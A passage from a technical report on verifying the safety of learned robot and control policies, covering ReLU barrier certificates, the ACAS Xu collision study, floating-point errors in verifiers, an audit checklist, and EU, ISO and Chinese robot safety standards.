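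Networks with ReLUs have an additional problem. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where it has no derivative, and the usual barrier condition needs one. The kinks have zero area, so a random test almost never lands on one. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example that shows why the kinks still matter. The system has two state variables, and the command acts directly only on the first:

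ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The candidate is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLUs can compute exactly. Its safe set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the centre. On every flat piece of h, some command u satisfies the barrier condition. Just to the right of the top corner, u must be about −5 or lower, and just to the left it must be about +5 or higher. At the corner itself, x₂ increases at 5 per second whatever the command, so the system leaves through the top. From x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.3, well inside the diamond, it leaves within 0.42 seconds under any controller.

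The corrected condition is exact and also covers the kinks. At each point on the boundary, some command has to keep the state within one of the adjoining flat pieces without letting h fall. The verifier checks every piece that the boundary crosses and every place where those pieces meet.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found a simpler exact condition for a valid certificate when the system's controller is already fixed. It requires no separate check where the network's linear pieces meet, and it can prove a certificate wrong as well as right. They tested 24 networks on systems with two to six state variables and refuted seven of them. Refuting a certificate shows that this function cannot prove the system safe, not that the system is unsafe. The method is far from handling a robot policy. The slowest case,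 with six state variables and 24 neurons, took about 8,000 times as long as the fastest.

Researchers have tried several ways to obtain valid certificates:

- *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) alternates between training and verification. Whenever the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again.
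- Zhang, Gao and Qin (2024), in *SEEV*, train the network to have fewer flat pieces along the boundary, which makes exact verification faster.
- *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the training loss over whole sets of states instead of single points. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid.

A certificate can also fail because the controller acts in discrete steps. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) notes that a linear approximation of the safety condition can lose forward invariance in discrete time. To address this, the paper uses a stricter safety function that includes a bound on the approximation error.

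### Verified decisions that still led to collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a huge table of advice, and researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks that together were about 1,000 times smaller than the table. Once a second, one of the networks outputs its advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The networks became one of the most popular benchmarks for neural network verifiers.

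Most of that work proved properties of single decisions, such as that the network advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proving this does not show that the turn is early enough to avoid a collision, or that the network won't advise the opposite turn a few seconds later. Similarly, a proof that the kitchen arm's policy never commands a movement towards a hand less than 30 cm away would be of little use, because an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 73 cm to stop in time.

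Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the whole system safe under favourable assumptions. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. The protected aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows all advice exactly and at once, and the sensors make no errors. A collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The method works backwards from the collisions:

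1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and latest advice.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the network on every grid point. Keep the states in which it gives the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves that the collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system is inactive at that distance, so the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
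5. Replay the path with the original network, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and try again.

The first attempt divided the collisions into about 1.27 million sets. Finding a collision that also occurred with the original networks usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the protected aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the protected aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

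A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and involved a much slower intruder. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°, two very different inputs to the network that represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Robot controllers that receive joint angles as plain numbers could have similar jumps.

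Random testing would probably have missed the most unusual cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking, and found about seven collisions. The protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. Simulation found collisions more often when the aircraft were at the same altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters.

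The repaired guarantee is narrower and applies to a slightly different system. The method proves, in 32 minutes, that no collision occurs if the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs to the grid before running the network. However, the proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the method to continuous time.

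The method only runs the network, so it works for networks of any size or type. But Bak and Tran's grid covered only five quantities, and a policy that works from camera images has far too many inputs for a grid.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software and sometimes varies between runs. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

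Many verifiers assume that a network computes without rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which a verifier had guaranteed that no small change would alter the network's classification, but such a change did alter it when the network ran on a real computer. They conclude that a verifier has to account for rounding in both the network and its own calculations.

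Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can account carefully for rounding and still give a wrong guarantee for the deployed network. Some verifiers correctly bound the output of the ideal network, but the deployed network's output can fall outside those bounds if it adds numbers in a different order. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong guarantees for networks built to mislead verifiers. A certifier who receives a network from an untrusted supplier therefore needs to verify it as it will run on the robot's own hardware.

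Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, offers a repair for one fast kind of certificate. The original check compares the winning class's lead over each other class with the largest change that a small disturbance could cause:

lead > L · ε

where ε is the size of the disturbance and L limits how quickly the lead can change. Murray adds a bound on the rounding error, which has to hold for every input within ε of the original one. The check becomes

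lead > L · ε + rounding bound

and the program also confirms that no number becomes too large for the format. An optional step runs the network at higher precision to obtain a tighter bound. The table shows the share of test inputs that the method could certify for three of the six networks in the study.

| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
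| Handwritten characters | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle-physics measurements | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

On the other three networks, including rounding lowered the result by between 0.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The drop was largest for the photographs because they have many input values compared with the size of the disturbance. The network architecture doesn't explain the drop, since the first row uses the same one. This is discouraging for robot cameras, whose images have many more values. The correction didn't lower the result in a 64-bit format, but in a 16-bit format the method could not certify any input. Large policies often run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory.

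Rounding seems to be a minor risk for normally trained networks in the 32-bit format. Murray's false certificates for these networks involved disturbances of about two millionths or less, and a search at the sizes researchers usually test found none. When the same networks ran in a 16-bit format, the false certificates involved much larger disturbances, of up to about 0.009. A shield that compares distances can allow for small rounding errors by adding a fraction of a millimetre to its margin. Rounding matters more when a verifier proves a property with no margin. It also affects accident investigations, because recomputing a logged chunk on a different processor may give slightly different actions.

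### Correct proofs about the wrong world

A proof can also be correct for its model of the world but not apply to the place where the robot works. Katz and colleagues' runway proof covers only generated images. They measured the gap by finding the closest image that their generator could produce for each training image. One version of the generator produced too little variety, which would make a proof cover fewer real images. The measurement uses only images that the team had already collected, so a perfect score is possible even if none of them shows rain.

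Numbers estimated from data, such as RAIL's limit on acceleration, have the same weakness. Engineers can partly address it by monitoring the assumption while the robot runs. For example, a program can measure the arm's acceleration and trigger a stop as soon as the limit is exceeded, but the guarantee no longer holds by then.

### A checklist for auditing a new claim

1. Write the claim in one sentence, and note if it covers one action, a continuous motion or a whole rollout. If it covers one action at a time, ask for the argument that connects those actions to collisions.
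2. Try the theorem on the simplest system that meets its conditions, such as a point on a line with no controller. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the false theorem about random disturbances.
3. Be suspicious of "with probability one" in a system with Gaussian disturbances and limited motors. Ask if the noise enters before or after the safety correction.
4. List the published theorems that the proof borrows, and search for corrections to each of them.
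5. For a learned certificate, ask for the output of a verifier. A low training loss or a clean random test is not enough. Check that the verifier covered the kinks, and that the proof covers the time between control steps.
6. Find the edges of the range that the proof covers, and run extra trials there. Include the slowest and fastest motions, objects that have just entered the sensors' range, and angles that jump from −180° to +180°.
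7. Compare the verified system with the one on the robot. The weights, number format, processor, software version and number of denoising steps should all match. If the proof assumes rounded inputs, the robot has to round them too.
8. Ask where each constant came from, and recalculate the result with a worse value. In the kitchen example, doubling the reaction delay to 0.2 seconds raises the required separation from 0.73 m to 0.99 m.
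9. Identify an experiment that could have contradicted the claim. If the filter and the evaluation use the same distance calculation, an error in it will go unnoticed in both. A force sensor or a second tracking system provides an independent check.
10. Have someone outside the team search for counterexamples, preferably by working backwards from an accident. Confirm any result on the real software before deciding if the theorem, an assumption or the code is at fault.

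## What standards and regulators require of a robot with a learned policy

When a manufacturer calls an industrial robot certified, it is usually referring to the robot's safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone walks through a light curtain, and to how rarely the equipment behind each function fails. The rules for industrial robots do not require a proof about the policy, the network that chooses the motions, and the assessment may not cover the policy at all.

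### Safety functions and performance levels

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function roughly as one that eliminates or reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. For the kitchen arm, the function could be "stop the tool before it can touch a hand". It depends on all the equipment between the hand and the motors, including the sensor, the controller that evaluates its signal, and the brakes.

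ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related controls of machines, grades their reliability in five performance levels (PL). Another family of standards uses a similar scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

| Performance level | Matching SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
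| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act, whether or not anyone is near the robot. Engineers calculate the rate of these failures from data on the parts, because testing for it would take centuries. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously ten times per million hours. A daily self-test finds every fault. The chance that both channels fail independently on the same day is (24 × 10⁻⁵)², or about 0.002 double failures per million hours. If 2% of failures have a common cause that disables both channels, such as overheating, they add 0.2 per million hours. The total of about 0.2 is within the range for PL d.

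This arithmetic suits parts that break at random. A programming error recurs whenever the same inputs do, so the standards control it through rules on how engineers specify, write and test software. A trained network fits neither approach well, because its weights do not wear out and a reviewer cannot check them line by line against a specification.

The statistical guarantees described earlier are also far too weak to fill the gap. A filter that failed dangerously in 1% of one-minute tasks would do so 0.6 times an hour, which is 600,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

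### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for safety-related control functions in general, along with a structure in which no single fault disables the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a company that sells compliance software, explains that the 2025 edition lists the functions separately and gives each a default level:

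- **Emergency stop:** PL c.
- **Protective stop**, which a device such as a scanner triggers: PL d.
- **Reduced speed**, no more than 250 mm/s: PL d.
- **Enabling function**, such as a switch that an operator has to hold down near a moving robot: PL d, where the application needs one.

A designer can depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop has the lowest level on the list, probably because people rely on the protective stop, rather than the emergency stop, to work when no one has noticed the danger. The Machinery Regulation likewise treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

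The new edition also creates a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and these robots usually need only PL b. The requirements for a learned policy may therefore be lighter on a small, weak arm than on a large one.

Several of the standard's other safety functions match the assumptions behind a braking shield. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on robots themselves, lists functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and a mandatory method for measuring both. The kitchen arm's 0.73 m separation depends on braking at 5 m/s². Unlike a researcher's measurement of a few stops, a rated limit on stopping distance would give that assumption a known reliability.

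The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm may be acceptable when it hands over a sponge but not when it picks up a knife. This complicates validation for a VLA, whose main attraction is that it accepts new written instructions. An integrator would have to restrict the robot to the tasks and objects in the risk assessment, or show that the safeguards are sufficient for anything it might pick up.

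ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults, so it does not apply to a robot that cooks in someone's home.

### Who assesses a robot in the European Union

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires an outside assessment only for machines in certain listed categories. An ordinary robot arm is not on the list, so the manufacturer checks the design itself, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

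The list includes logic units for safety functions and sensors that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these components internally only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

A notified body must always take part in assessing a safety component that relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer can choose whether the body examines a sample design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, or examines each unit separately. The same rule applies to learned safety systems built into a machine, but the assessment then covers only those systems. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function.

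The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after delivery. This would exclude nearly every policy and filter described so far, because their weights stay fixed during operation. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broader reading based on capability, under which a system that learned its behaviour before deployment can still qualify, but this reading is not official. The European Commission's guide to the Regulation should help, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission guide's editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026. The four chapters that experts endorsed in November cover other subjects. Until the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer with a learned safety filter would be wise to plan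 for a notified body.

Some rules apply even when the policy is kept outside the safety function. A control system that counts as self-evolving and operates with varying levels of autonomy must not cause the robot to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A shield can keep the robot within that space but can't keep it to its task, since the robot could put a sponge into a hot pan without leaving the permitted space. The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at all times, to record the decisions of software-based safety systems, and to keep that data for a year.

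Some general requirements affect how a braking shield is designed. PACS lets the arm resume moving when the person moves away, and the Regulation permits automatic restarts if they create no hazard. If the motors stay powered during a stop, the control system has to monitor the standstill. Objects in the gripper must not fall, even during a power cut, so a gripper that opens when it loses power would be unsuitable for carrying knives.

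A software update can count as a substantial modification under the Regulation, and whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, making certain new protective measures necessary. A restaurant that fine-tuned its robot to handle boiling oil could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties. A policy update that the manufacturer planned would not count, but the manufacturer would still have to include it in the risk assessment.

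In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports a different view of updates. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that trust should come from robots continuously learning from every failure. This is reasonable for a policy outside the safety function, but if the learned component is the safety function, each round of learning changes the system that the assessor approved.

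The Regulation does not apply to machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories, so the robots in most of the experiments described earlier never had to comply. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, so a company selling a cooking robot for the home would first have to determine which law applies.

The new edition of ISO 10218 became an official European standard under the old directive on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows it is legally presumed to meet the directive's corresponding requirements. A manufacturer who wants the same presumption after 20 January 2027 needs to check whether the Commission has also listed the standard under the Regulation.

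### How the AI Act now treats machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have imposed a second set of requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

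The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, a notified body may have to assess a learned safety component without detailed AI requirements in the Regulation.

The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the amendment's explanatory text, AI that only automates a task or improves performance does not have this purpose. The definition therefore seems to exclude a policy that moves ingredients into a pan.

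However, a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property. A policy could meet that condition if nothing else stops the robot from hitting someone. If an independent safety function prevents the collision, the manufacturer has a better argument that the policy's failure is not dangerous, at least for collisions.

### Keeping the policy outside the safety function

The usual way to meet these rules is to give the policy no control over the stop. For a robot arm, the design works as follows:

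1. The policy runs on an ordinary computer with a graphics card and sends targets to the robot's motion controller.
2. A separate safety controller, with two channels that check each other, receives signals from a rated scanner and from sensors in the joints.
3. If someone enters the protected zone, or the arm exceeds its speed limit, the safety controller stops the arm whatever the policy commands.
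4. The policy cannot change the zone or the speed limit, and it cannot cancel the stop.

An assessor can then assume that the policy may issue any command, which is the same assumption used in the proof for a braking shield. Engineers can retrain the policy without recalculating the reliability of the stop, as long as the risk assessment covers the new tasks. ISO allows the safety functions for a shared workspace to be part of the robot, a separate protective device, or both.

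Safety-rated sensors usually provide less information than research systems. A typical safety laser scanner measures distances in a single plane, often at leg height, so it can detect a person but not locate their hands. The protected zone therefore has to allow for an outstretched arm in any direction. In simulations by Thumm and colleagues, a simple rule of this kind let the robot arm complete far less of its motion than a shield that tracked the person's body.

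Most of the research methods could not serve as the safety function in their present form.

| Method | Main obstacle to a safety rating |
|---|---|
| Braking shield | The distance check is simple, but rated sensors that track individual body parts are rare |
| Barrier filter with cameras | Vision models can miss an obstacle or name the wrong one, and the filter may run on an ordinary graphics card |
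| Latent safety filter | The encoder, world model and value function are all learned |
| Failure alarm | The alarm can miss failures |
| Constrained sampling or safety training | The protection is part of the policy, with no independent equipment behind it |

The braking shield is the closest to a product. Its distance check is fast, and a safety-rated controller could run a similar calculation if engineers established the longest time it could take. The tracking system is harder to replace. If a camera network loses sight of a hand once in a thousand hours without reporting a fault, the complete function fails a thousand times as often as PL d allows, however reliable the controller is.

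Researchers have paid limited attention to this problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer addressed standards. The unrated methods are still useful as a second layer in a product, but the manufacturer cannot count them towards the required performance level.

A 2024 technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC TR 5469, follows the same division. It sets no requirements, but it classifies AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to being completely separate from one. An intermediate category covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. A generative policy behind a shield seems to belong there, because a policy that often reaches towards people makes the shield act more often, and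 each time it acts, a hidden fault in the shield could cause harm.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class and, with additional methods, for the second. No known methods are sufficient for the third. ISO and the IEC began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

### Robots that fall when they stop

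Every safeguard described so far assumes that a robot at rest is safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If a 1.7 m, 60 kg robot topples like a rigid rod, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s, and the fall releases about 500 J. That is roughly a thousand times the 0.49 J that SARA shield permits for a blunt contact with a hand, although only part of the energy would go into a person the robot struck.

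The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Cutting the power to a walking robot beside a person creates such a risk, because the robot could fall on them. The Regulation lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary, so the robot could kneel or sit down before losing power. But this requires the motors, balance sensors and balance controller to keep working for a second or more, which makes them all part of the safety function. If the balance controller is a neural network, the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess it. The robot must also remain safe if its battery fails, and it may then be unable to kneel under power. Keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall avoids these problems, but it also prevents the robot from working close to people.

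ISO has not finished a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal that ISO members considered, none existed or was in development at the time. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee stage by mid-2026. It covers robots with legs or balancing wheels in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves household robots to other standards. A trade guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) found that none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoid and legged robots had been published. One of them, the new edition of the service robot standard ISO 13482, was awaiting final approval.

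*International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that companies using two-legged robots currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. *ISO/FDIS 18646-5*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes a final draft of tests of how well legged service robots walk, and specifies that the tests are not for verifying safety requirements. A certifier should therefore not accept a good walking score as evidence that a robot falls safely.

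### China's planned standards

China is preparing a much larger set of rules specifically for humanoids. TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) describes a February framework covering components, complete robots, applications, safety and ethics. In August, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The standards would include methods for testing and grading what a robot can do, a system of unique identifiers, and rules on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

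On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards and invited comments until 9 December. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), names one on the electrical safety of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), adds that the nine include standards on mechanical safety and ethical design. Under the ethics proposal, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

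The mechanical standard is most likely to affect a learned policy's motions. The ministry is still consulting on whether to start these projects, so manufacturers do not yet have finished requirements to test a robot against.
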